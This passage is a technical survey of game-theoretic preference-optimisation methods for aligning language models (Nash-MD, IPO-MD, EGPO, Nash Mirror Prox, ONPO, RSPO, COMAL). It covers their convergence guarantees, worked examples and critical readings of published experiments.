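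Munos and colleagues instead mix the models at each token. Both models take the prompt and the answer so far as input and produce scores (logits) for the next token. The sampler averages the two sets of scores with weights 1 − β and β, converts the result into probabilities and draws a token.

Sampling token by token gives a different distribution from the exact mixture, because the sampler normalises at every token. Suppose an answer has two tokens, β is 0.5, and both models start with X or Z equally often. After Z, both models give the second token the same distribution. After X, there are two possible tokens, to which the policy gives probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference model gives 0.1 and 0.9. The token-by-token sampler starts with X half the time. In the exact mixture, each answer that starts with X has a weight of 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.15, for a total of 0.3, while the answers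 that start with Z have a total weight of 0.5. The exact mixture starts with X 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5% of the time.

In general, the exact mixture's probability for an answer is proportional to the sampler's probability multiplied by the normalising sums at every token. Each sum is 1 where the models agree about the next token and smaller where they disagree. The exact mixture therefore favours answers on which the models agree throughout more than the sampler does, because the sampler chooses each token without accounting for later disagreements. Small differences compound over a long answer. If the sums average 0.99 along one 50-token answer and 0.97 along another, the sampler's probability for the first answer relative to the second is too low by a factor of about 2.8.

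*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) makes the same distinction between local normalisation, which uses a separate constant for each prefix, and global normalisation, which uses one constant for all texts. Munos and colleagues leave the size of the difference in Nash-MD to future work, and their convergence theorem covers only the exact mixture.

The sampler needs no extra storage if the reference model is already in memory for the penalty. But it must run both models for every token of the opponent's answer, which roughly doubles the compute needed to generate that answer when the models are the same size.

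### What a fixed weight changes

The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG (PG stands for "policy gradient"), uses the general training step from the first section, with the token-by-token mixture as the opponent. It takes a single gradient step against each mixture instead of finding the full solution that the theory requires.

Nash-MD-PG also applies its KL penalty to the reference model and not to the mixture. For a single step this makes no difference to the direction. If sg again marks a copy that the gradient treats as constant, then

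$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta, \mathrm{sg}(m)\big) = \beta\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \mu)$$

because the policy's divergence from an identical copy of itself has zero gradient.

More importantly, Nash-MD-PG keeps β fixed and separates it from the step size. In the theorem, the reference model's weight is 2/(t + 2), which falls from 1 in the first update to 0.5 in the third and 0.02 in the hundredth, so the opponent gets steadily closer to the current policy. Munos and colleagues suggest a decaying β as future work. The *Nash-MD Trainer* in Hugging Face's open-source training library sets the weight to 0.5 by default. Users can supply a list of values, one per epoch, but the documentation describes the weight as typically fixed.

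With a fixed β, training has a different end point. Calandriello and colleagues show that Nash-MD-PG can stop only at a policy that is the best response to its own mixture with the reference model:

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ m)}{\tau}\right)$$

Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by μ(y)^β turns the left side into the mixture:

$$m(y) \propto \mu(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\, P(y \succ m)}{\tau}\right)$$

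This is the equilibrium condition for a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − β), so the mixture is the equilibrium of that game, while the trained policy is only a best response to the mixture. With a constant step size η, the exact Nash-MD update has the same end point, with β = ητ, which is why the theorem requires step sizes that shrink to zero. If self-play converges, it reaches the equilibrium for the original penalty τ, whatever the step size.

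The table gives the end points in the three-answer example at τ = 0.1, with exploitability measured without penalties.

| β | Penalty for which the mixture is the equilibrium | Mixture (A, B, C) | Trained policy (A, B, C) | Policy's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.33 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.48, 0.20, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.19, 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.30 | 0.44, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.12 |
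| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.58, 0.17, 0.25 | 0.43, 0.08, 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64, 0.19, 0.16 | 0.51, 0.03, 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.30 |

A small fixed weight on the reference model does little harm here, but a large one brings back much of the weakness of training against the reference model alone. A developer who wanted the equilibrium itself could deploy the mixture, but would have to run both models for every token generated for users.

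Nash-MD with shrinking steps targets the equilibrium of the regularised game, but neither Nash-MD nor IPO-MD, a related method, does so with a fixed β above zero. Papers sometimes omit this distinction. For example, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods among the algorithms that target this equilibrium.

### IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues propose IPO-MD, which combines the mixture with the IPO loss. It samples both answers from the mixture, uses the judge to compare them, and trains the policy on the pair as in online IPO. It reduces to online IPO at β = 0 and to IPO on fresh pairs from the reference model at β = 1.

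Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD use the same opponent but take their training answers from different sources. Let g(y) be the first section's training step for an answer y, averaged over rival answers drawn from the mixture.

Nash-MD-PG moves along the average of g over the policy's own answers, while IPO-MD moves along the average of g over the mixture's answers. The two directions agree at β = 0 and generally differ otherwise. When the policy is the best response to the mixture, the bracket in that step is the same for every answer, so both averages are zero and the two methods share the end points in the table above.

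IPO-MD also learns from both answers in each pair, whereas Nash-MD-PG changes the probability of only one. Using both can make the gradient less noisy. Calandriello and colleagues prove this for β = 0 under a condition on the policy and the judge's preferences, but the condition doesn't always hold.

### The summarisation sweep

Munos and colleagues tested how the weight affects a model that summarises Reddit posts. All runs started from the same fine-tuned T5X-L model, which has about 770 million parameters. The training judge was a preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. Its preferences matched people's on about 78% of held-out comparisons. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and used a penalty of τ = 0.008, which they chose for all the runs after trying four values.

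PaLM 2 Large judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of final policies, with a sampling error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The training judge compared 1,000 pairs, with an error of at most 3.2 points, and its scores include the KL penalties.

| β | Against self-play: PaLM 2 | Against self-play: training objective | Against the starting model: PaLM 2 | Against the starting model: training objective |
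|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 54.7% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 50.6% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 50.9% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 40.6% | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 24.4% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 18.5% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| 1 (starting model) | 21.1% | 8.2% | 94.3% | 93.3% |

Munos and colleagues conclude that intermediate weights from 0.125 to 0.375 are better than either extreme. The decline at high weights is clear, since every policy from β = 0.625 upwards scores below self-play with both judges. The benefit of low weights is less certain. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rate over self-play falls from 59.2% at β = 0.125 to 50.4% at 0.25, then rises to 54.5% at 0.375. A steady benefit from mixing wouldn't produce this pattern. Each weight has only one run, so part of the 59.2% may be luck.

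The model trained at β = 0.125 beat all 13 other models in the PaLM 2 comparison, including the starting model, one trained with standard RLHF and four Nash-EMA models. Munos and colleagues describe self-play as vulnerable to exploitation by Nash-MD models and mention that self-play can cycle. But this result isn't evidence of a cycle, because a model that beats every other model may just be better.

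The β = 1 run was trained only to score highly against the starting model, with the penalty counted. Yet the last row of the table shows that self-play, which never trained against the starting model, did better on this objective, by 98.1% to 93.3%. The order was the same with PaLM 2. The exact solution to the β = 1 objective would have scored at least as well as self-play, so the run must have ended well short of it. Poor optimisation must therefore be part of the reason it lost to the other models.

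Munos and colleagues suggest that this run overfitted the preference model to the starting model's summaries. Overfitting could explain a low PaLM 2 score alongside a high training score, but this run scored low on both. An easily beaten opponent gives a weak training signal, which may have slowed learning. All the runs used the same learning rate and number of steps, which may have suited some opponents better than others.

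The self-play run probably fell short of its target as well. At the regularised equilibrium, no policy can score above 50% on the training objective. The policy trained at β = 0.125 scored 54.7% against self-play, which is slightly more than sampling error would explain. So the sweep mainly compares how much the policies learned in 10,000 steps with shared settings, and is much weaker evidence of which end point is best.

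### The comparison with separate tuning

Calandriello and colleagues used a policy and a preference model of the same sizes as before, but took the prompts from XSum, a dataset of news articles. They tuned each method separately, searching over penalties and, for methods with a β, over the values 0.125 and 0.25. They picked the best checkpoint by its win rate against a fixed baseline trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model. They then repeated each method with three random seeds and used PaLM 2 to compare every seed of one method with every seed of another.

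The table gives the average win rate of the method in each row. The standard deviations across the nine comparisons range from 0.4 to 4.1 percentage points.

| | Against IPO-MD | Against Nash-MD-PG | Against online DPO | Against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | – | 60.8% | 60.0% | 77.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 39.2% | – | 48.0% | 72.9% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD tied. The win rate was 1.5 points from 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so using the mixture instead of the current policy as the opponent had no detectable effect. However, the test covers only a small change of opponent, because the best β for IPO-MD was 0.125, the lower of the two values tried.

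IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG differed much more, although both used the mixture with β = 0.125 as the opponent. They had different losses, sources of training answers, learning rates and penalties (the best τ was 1 for IPO-MD and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG). In this experiment, the rest of the method mattered far more than a small change of opponent.

Mixing seemed more useful away from the best settings. Calandriello and colleagues also trained IPO-MD with a lower learning rate and evaluated it after 12,000, 16,000 and 20,000 steps. They report that mixing improved its win rate over the baseline most of the time. Mixing may make training less sensitive to the choice of settings without improving the best result, though they didn't test this directly.

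The theory of end points probably doesn't describe these runs either. At τ = 1, the exact solution for online IPO can't make any answer more than e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as it was under the starting model. Online IPO beat the baseline 79.1% of the time, which the exact solution could do only if the starting model already beat it at least 29% of the time. In the earlier experiment, where Munos and colleagues chose their baseline by the same procedure, the starting model beat it 1% of the time. The prompts were different, but such a large gap suggests that training ended far from the exact solution, or that the penalty was weaker in the code than in the formula.

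## Opponents taken one update ahead

Plain self-play goes in cycles because each step trains the model against a policy that the same step then replaces. Nash-MD compensates by pulling the opponent towards the reference model. The methods in this section instead train against a prediction of the next policy.

Ideally, the prediction would be exact. Without a penalty, the update would then be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_{t+1})\big)$$

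This is the proximal point method. Taking logarithms and using the fact that an equilibrium π\* never wins less than half the time gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}, \pi_t)$$

Every step that changes the policy brings it closer to the equilibrium, however long the step is. But π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update, so practical methods have to approximate it.

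### A trial step and a real step

The extragradient method, also called mirror prox, first takes a trial step against the current policy. It then goes back to the original policy and takes the real step against the trial one. With a penalty of strength τ, the two steps are

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})\big)$$

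The trial step is the ordinary self-play update. The table shows one update of the three-answer example, with no penalty and η = 3.

| | A | B | C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Win rate against the current policy | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.62 | |
| Trial policy | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Win rate against the trial policy | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.72 | |
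| New policy | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Plain self-play would keep the trial policy, which has an exploitability of 0.22. The two-step update does slightly better at 0.19, though both are worse than the starting point. The methods differ more clearly in their divergence from the equilibrium, which falls from 0.24 to 0.20 with the two-step update and rises to 0.31 with plain self-play. Over more updates, they also differ clearly in exploitability.

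| Updates | Plain self-play (A, B, C) | Exploitability | Two-step update (A, B, C) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71, 0.15, 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.64, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.68, 0.07, 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49, 0.12, 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.04, 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.30, 0.17, 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.11, 0.05, 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.19, 0.42, 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.01, 0.91, 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.34, 0.26, 0.39 | 0.03 |

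A two-step update needs two sets of win rates, so five of them use as many sets as ten plain steps. Exploitability is still lower, at 0.08 after the five two-step updates and 0.34 after the ten plain steps. However, the prediction fails if the steps are too long. Near the equilibrium of this example, steps with η above about 4.3 push the policy away from it.

### Reusing the previous round's signal

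The optimistic version avoids the second set of comparisons. It assumes that win rates will change in the next round as they did in the last one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\Big(\eta\,\big[\,2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\,\big]\Big)$$

Near the example's equilibrium, with η = 1, each optimistic update shrinks the remaining distance by about 2.9%. The two-step update shrinks it by about 2.6% and uses twice as many comparisons. The optimistic version works only with shorter steps than the two-step version, up to η = 2.5.

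### What the theorems guarantee

Three methods for language models use these ideas. *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nash Mirror Prox, which uses the two-step update. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* does too. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ONPO, which uses the optimistic update.

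In the table, K is the number of updates, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and π\* is the equilibrium of the game named in the third column.

| Method | What converges | Game | Guarantee | Conditions, besides exact win rates and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Mirror Prox | Last policy | With penalty | KL(π\*, π_K) ≤ (1 + 2τ)^(−K)/(2τ) | τ at most ½; training starts at the reference model |
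| EGPO | Last policy | With penalty | KL(π\*, π_K) ≤ (1 − ητ)^K KL(π\*, π_0) | η at most 1/(τ + 2\|Y\| + 1) |
| ONPO | Average policy | Without penalty | Exploitability falls in proportion to 1/K | η at most ½ |
| ONPO | Last policy | Without penalty | KL(π\*, π_K) shrinks geometrically | η at most ⅛; only one equilibrium |

The last-policy guarantees are all linear rates, meaning the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor at each update. At τ = 0.1, the bound for Nash Mirror Prox falls below 0.1 after 22 updates, compared with about 8,000 for Nash-MD and at least 32,000 for INPO.

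Nash Mirror Prox defines each step as a best response with two penalties, one of strength τ towards the reference model and one of strength τ′ towards the current policy. Solving for the policy gives the two-step formulas above, with η = 1/(τ + τ′). In exact form, Nash Mirror Prox and EGPO are therefore the same algorithm, and only the step sizes allowed by their proofs differ. Nash Mirror Prox allows any τ′ of at least ½, so η can be as large as 1.67 at τ = 0.1. EGPO's proof allows η only up to 0.14 with three answers and 0.005 with a hundred, so for a language model it guarantees almost no progress per update. The theorem for Nash Mirror Prox also covers EGPO's exact update, and its bound doesn't depend on the number of answers.

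EGPO's analysis also shows that if the estimated win rates have independent errors with variance σ², convergence is just as fast as without noise but stops at a floor of 4σ² log(3|Y|)/τ. In the three-answer example at τ = 0.1, keeping this floor below 0.1 takes about 220 comparisons per answer for each set of win rates.

Both papers also cover the game without a penalty, using a small τ and a uniform reference policy. The number of updates then grows roughly as one over the desired exploitability. A uniform reference policy is of little use with language models, because almost every random string of tokens is gibberish.

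ONPO needs no penalty, but its guarantees have weaknesses. The paper bounds the average policy's duality gap by 4√D/K, where D is the largest KL divergence any policy can have from the starting model and K is the number of rounds. But with the prescribed step size, the proof gives roughly 4D/K once D exceeds 1. Since the duality gap can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative after the three or five rounds in the experiments unless D is very small.

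The linear rate for ONPO's last policy requires a unique equilibrium. Uniqueness fails if the equilibrium uses an answer that has another wording the judge treats identically. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace uniqueness with the condition that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. The linear rate then holds after an initial phase. The three-answer cycle satisfies this condition, but a game with an answer too poor to appear in any equilibrium does not.

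In either case, the rate depends on the game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) proves that the last policy of the optimistic update can take arbitrarily long to converge across two-player zero-sum games of a given size. The proof uses games with two options per player that aren't preference games, so it doesn't settle whether preference games can be this slow, but it shows that a rate with an unspecified constant can still allow very slow convergence. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that a two-step method with a very long trial step avoids the slowdown in one such game. Purely cyclic games are easier. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove linear rates for both optimistic and extragradient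 methods in a class of games that includes the three-answer cycle.

Nan and colleagues point out a more general limitation, which is that these analyses mostly treat the preference game as known. In practice, the policy learns only from the comparisons that its own sampling produces.

### How each method works in a language model

EGPO stays fairly close to the theory. It draws two training answers, y and y′, from a broad distribution and a third answer, y″, from the opponent. The judge compares each training answer with y″, and the loss is the average of

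$$\left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\mu(y')} - \frac{I(y, y'') - I(y', y'')}{\tau} \right)^2$$

where I is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The trial step is one gradient step on this loss with the current policy as opponent. The real step starts from the original weights and uses the trial policy as opponent. Each real update therefore takes two training iterations, and the trainer must keep both sets of weights.

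The gradient matches the exact update only if y and y′ are sampled uniformly from all possible answers. *EGPO* approximates this by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature, choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each position.

Nash Mirror Prox departs further from its theory. The language-model version has no trial policy. Both answers come from the current policy, and the model takes one gradient step per batch. The two-step structure survives only as an extra penalty of strength τ′ that pulls the policy towards a slowly moving copy of itself, called the target. After each step, the target's weights θ̄ move a fraction κ of the way to the current weights θ:

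$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\, \bar\theta + \kappa\, \theta$$

κ thus determines how far the target lags. At κ = 0 the target stays at the starting model, and at κ = 1 it is only one step behind. In between, the policy takes about 1/κ gradient steps against a nearly fixed target, which approximates one proximal point step. A small κ makes each of these steps more accurate but allows fewer of them. If training settles, the target catches up with the policy and the extra penalty disappears, so the end point is still the regularised equilibrium for τ.

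This approach keeps a third model in memory, alongside the policy and the reference model. Tiapkin and colleagues report no significant increase in running time.

They trained for about 467 steps with κ = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The model with κ = 0.1 beat the one with 0.5 in 53.4% of comparisons and the one with 0.01 in 51.5%. They also had to abandon the theoretical step size. With τ′ = 1, preliminary runs produced an overly conservative policy, so the final run used τ′ = 0.001 and τ = 0.0001.

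In each round, ONPO collects one set of comparisons and trains on it twice. It first fits an auxiliary policy, then fits the next policy, starting from the auxiliary policy as the anchor. Together, the two fits approximate the optimistic formula. The second fit requires no additional answers or judgements, but it adds training time.

Starting from an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, ONPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.3% for INPO. With Llama-3-8B, ONPO scored 48.6% and INPO 44.2%. On Arena-Hard, ONPO led by 4.4 points with Mistral and trailed by 0.6 with Llama.

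Zhang and colleagues see these results as support for their theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of optimism. They gave every method the same prompts and number of rounds, but ONPO's second fit may have helped only by adding more training. A control that ran INPO for the same total number of passes would help test this. ONPO also used η = 100, which is 800 times the largest step in its last-policy theorem. The scores have no error bars.

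### Changing only the opponent

*EGPO* comes closer to a controlled comparison. It implements self-play, Nash-MD and EGPO with the same loss, the same high-temperature training answers and the same settings, so they differ mainly in where y″ comes from. All models are versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, trained at τ = 0.1 on safety-related prompts. The table gives the range of win rates across each method's two best checkpoints.

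| Method | Opponent | Against self-play | Against Nash-MD | Against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Current policy | – | 46–48% | 72–73% |
| Nash-MD | Mixture, β = 0.125 | 52–54% | – | 73% |
| EGPO | Trial policy | 56–58% | 53–56% | 77% |
| Nash-MD-PG | Mixture, β = 0.125 | 31–32% | 29–30% | 55% |

Looking ahead seems to help, and the mixture may help a little. Only the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD loses to self-play. The evidence is thin because the evaluation used only 100 prompts and the same judge as in training, and no runs were repeated. Training also limited answers to 64 tokens.

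The source of training answers mattered about as much as the opponent. Self-play with high-temperature answers beat ordinary online IPO, which trains on normal samples from the policy, in 58% to 59% of comparisons, even though both use the current policy as opponent.

A simulation by Tiapkin and colleagues was less favourable to EGPO. They trained small neural networks on games with 100 answers and cyclic preferences, using ten random seeds. Two-step updates weren't enough to stabilise training there, but Nash Mirror Prox, with κ shrinking over time, overtook every other method after about 1,000 steps.

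### Why self-play beat Nash-MD in 2025

In their language-model experiment, Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 60,000 prompts. The training judge was another Gemma-2-2B, and the final judge was a Gemma-2-9B trained on the same preference data. The table shows how often each row's method beat each column's method on 5,000 test prompts.

| | Online IPO | Regularised self-play | Online DPO | Nash-MD | Starting model |
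|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Mirror Prox | 52.9% | 53.8% | 56.1% | 64.0% | 87.2% |
| Online IPO | – | 50.4% | 52.6% | 61.2% | 84.5% |
| Regularised self-play | | – | 52.7% | 59.7% | 84.6% |
| Online DPO | | | – | 57.9% | 83.8% |
| Nash-MD | | | | – | 80.3% |

The error bars are at most 1.2 percentage points. They span three standard errors but cover only the sampling of test prompts, not the variation between training runs.

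Nash Mirror Prox's lead of 3.8 points over self-play isn't evidence for a look-ahead opponent, because both methods use the current policy as opponent. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the lead to the target penalty, which they describe as the only difference, but the penalty towards the reference model also differed, at 0.0001 for Nash Mirror Prox and 0.001 for self-play. Nash Mirror Prox also had more chances of a lucky run, because the search for good settings covered 18 combinations for it and six for self-play.

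Self-play's win over Nash-MD reverses the earlier sweep by Munos and colleagues, in which Nash-MD tied with self-play at β = 0.25 and won at 0.125. Several differences could contribute:

- **Learning from pairs.** The new self-play method learns from both answers in each pair, whereas Nash-MD-PG learns from only one. In the earlier sweep, self-play was Nash-MD-PG with β = 0, so both sides had this handicap.
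- **Penalty.** Nash-MD used τ = 0.0001 and self-play 0.001, whereas all runs in the earlier sweep shared one value.
- **Mixture weight.** Nash-MD used β = 0.25, not 0.125.
- **Training length and task.** The new runs lasted about 467 steps on general prompts, compared with 10,000 steps on summaries.

The first explanation has the most support. Online IPO, which also learns from both answers, beat Nash-MD-PG in 62% of comparisons in the XSum experiment by Calandriello and colleagues and in 61% to 62% in *EGPO*. The table's 61.2% is almost the same, despite different models, judges and tasks. The disadvantage disappears when the mixture opponent is combined with a loss that uses both training answers, as IPO-MD's tie with online IPO and the Nash-MD row in the *EGPO* table show.

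A software error is a less likely cause. *EGPO* reports that one version of Hugging Face's Nash-MD trainer sampled from the wrong policy when training used adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Tiapkin and colleagues built on the same library but trained all the weights, so this error shouldn't have affected them. Training with the mixture also took longer, with a full Nash-MD run taking about 24 hours on eight A100 processors while most other methods averaged 9.5 hours.

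## The opponent and the regularisation anchor told apart

In the last experiment, Nash Mirror Prox and self-play had the same opponent but different penalties. More often, two methods differ in both opponent and anchor. Nash-MD and SPPO, for example, have different opponents, and only Nash-MD is pulled towards the reference model, so a gap between their scores can't be attributed to either choice alone.

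### Opponents by anchors

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) and *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) also keep an anchor but replace it during training. Both aim to solve a penalised game, make its solution the new anchor and repeat the process.

| Opponent | Anchor: reference model throughout | Anchor: replaced less often than the opponent | Anchor: replaced whenever the opponent is |
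|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | Offline IPO | – | – |
| Current policy or last checkpoint | Online IPO, INPO, RSPO | COMAL | SPPO, SPIN, repeated IPO, DNO-Prct, MPO as implemented |
| Mixture of policy and reference | Nash-MD-PG, IPO-MD | – | – |
| Policy one update ahead | EGPO | – | ONPO |

If two methods use the same loss and training answers, comparing them within a column tests the effect of the opponent, and comparing them within a row tests the effect of the anchor. The *EGPO* experiment made a comparison within a column. Comparing RSPO with SPPO can test the anchor, because RSPO is SPPO with an anchor added.

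### RSPO and the choice of penalty

RSPO adds a term λR(π, μ) to SPPO's squared loss, where R measures how far the policy is from the reference model and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The geometric mixture in Nash-MD suits only the usual KL penalty, whereas RSPO samples from the policy as normal and can use other penalties. Tang and colleagues tried two penalties besides the usual KL(π, μ). The forward KL, KL(μ, π), penalises the policy for dropping answers that the reference model gives. The chi-squared divergence resembles the usual KL but penalises large increases in probability more heavily.

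With the usual KL, RSPO turns out to be a familiar method. It estimates the penalty as the average of (log π(y)/μ(y))² over the policy's own answers, and the loss is then lowest, apart from normalisation, at

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\, \mu(y)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}\, \exp\!\left( \frac{\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)}{1+\lambda} \right)$$

This is INPO's update with τ = λ/η. At λ = 0.5, the main setting, the reference model gets a weight of one third. If η stays at SPPO's value of 1000, τ is only 0.0005. RSPO's convergence theorem requires a step size no larger than the penalty strength, so it doesn't cover a run with these settings.

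All runs lasted three rounds of training and used PairRM as the judge. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, so a lower value means more varied answers.

| Penalty | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Mistral-7B: Self-BLEU | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Llama-3-8B: average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.1 | – | – | 36.6% | 1,948 |
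| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 | – | – |
| Usual KL | 34.2% | 0.691 | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| Usual and forward KL | 35.4% | 0.714 | 41.8% | 2,465 |

The usual reverse KL penalty accounts for most of the gain. It also made answers more varied, although it is generally thought to narrow them. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the reference model's answers, which self-play can lose without a penalty. Forward KL shortened answers and, on its own, lowered the score. On a third model, Gemma-2-2B, reverse KL added only 1.3 points.

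The opponent is the same in every row, so this is fairly direct evidence that the anchor matters. The size of the effect is less certain. Tang and colleagues compared penalty types and strengths on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which favours RSPO, and the score is sensitive to these choices. On Mistral-7B, reducing the weight on forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score by 3.2 points. ArmoRM, a separate reward model, gave nearly the same score to SPPO (0.716) and the combined penalty (0.719).

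The benefit may also depend on the judge. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, Tang and colleagues report an improvement of just 0.44 points. Removing INPO's penalty, in experiments with a different judge, lowered performance by one or two points. A pull towards the reference model should help most when the judge is easy to exploit. SPPO's results over nine rounds fit this explanation. Its length-controlled score peaked at 29.2% in the third round and ended at 24.5%, while the average answer grew from 2,051 to 3,402 characters. The unadjusted win rate fell by only about a point over the same rounds, so most of the decline reflects longer answers.

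### Two equilibria as training targets

A permanent anchor changes what self-play converges to. Let π_τ be the equilibrium of the regularised game. No policy π can gain by deviating from it, so

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tau \big[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau, \mu) \big]$$

A challenger can beat π_τ only by moving further from the reference model than π_τ has, and τ limits how much each extra unit of KL divergence can add to its win rate. In the three-answer example at τ = 0.1, the KL divergence from the reference model is 2.30 for always answering C and 0.19 for the equilibrium. The inequality therefore allows C a win rate of up to 0.71 against the equilibrium, and its actual win rate is 0.60.

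The unregularised equilibrium has no such weakness against distant challengers, but ordinary self-play may circle it forever. MPO and COMAL aim to reach it through a sequence of regularised games, each with a different anchor and therefore its own equilibrium. The exact solution of each game is one update of the proximal point method from the previous section, with η = 1/τ, so each new anchor is closer to the unregularised equilibrium than the last. The look-ahead methods approximate this update with a single trial step, whereas COMAL runs many self-play updates with the anchor fixed. In the limit, the policy and its anchor become identical, so the penalty disappears.

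The opponent still has to be the current policy within each game. The table shows results from solving successive games at τ = 0.1, replacing the anchor after each. In the last two columns, the opponent is a frozen copy of the anchor instead of the current policy.

| Games solved | Current policy as opponent (A, B, C) | Exploitability | Anchor as opponent (A, B, C) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
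| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.78, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.29, 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.09, 0.00, 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.00, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.26 |

The anchors follow the same schedule in both cases, and whether the policy converges depends only on the opponent. When the opponent is a copy of the anchor, each game amounts to one large multiplicative-weights step, which moves the policy away from the equilibrium when preferences are cyclic.

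### What the theorems require

COMAL's inner loop uses INPO's update. Liu and colleagues prove that with a constant step size its error shrinks geometrically, by a factor of 1 − ητ/2 per update. In the three-answer example at τ = 0.1, the resulting bound on the divergence falls below 0.1 after 67 updates, far sooner than the INPO paper's own bound does.

They also prove that COMAL's last policy converges when each game is solved only approximately, but the tolerance is extremely strict. For the three-answer example, the theorem requires a KL error below about 10⁻²⁵ in the first game, and the requirement tightens as the starting model's rarest answer becomes rarer. The example needs far less precision than this, so the requirement is probably much stricter than necessary, and it offers little guidance on how long to train a language model before replacing the anchor.

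The theorem also assumes that some equilibrium gives a positive probability to every answer the starting model can produce. This assumption, which Liu and colleagues call mild, fails whenever one answer beats all the others, because the equilibrium then consists of that answer alone. The sequence can still converge in such a game, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The linear convergence rate claimed for MPO applies within each regularised game. Across the whole sequence of games, Wang and colleagues prove only that the duality gap falls as one over the square root of the number of games.

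### What the policy loses with its anchor

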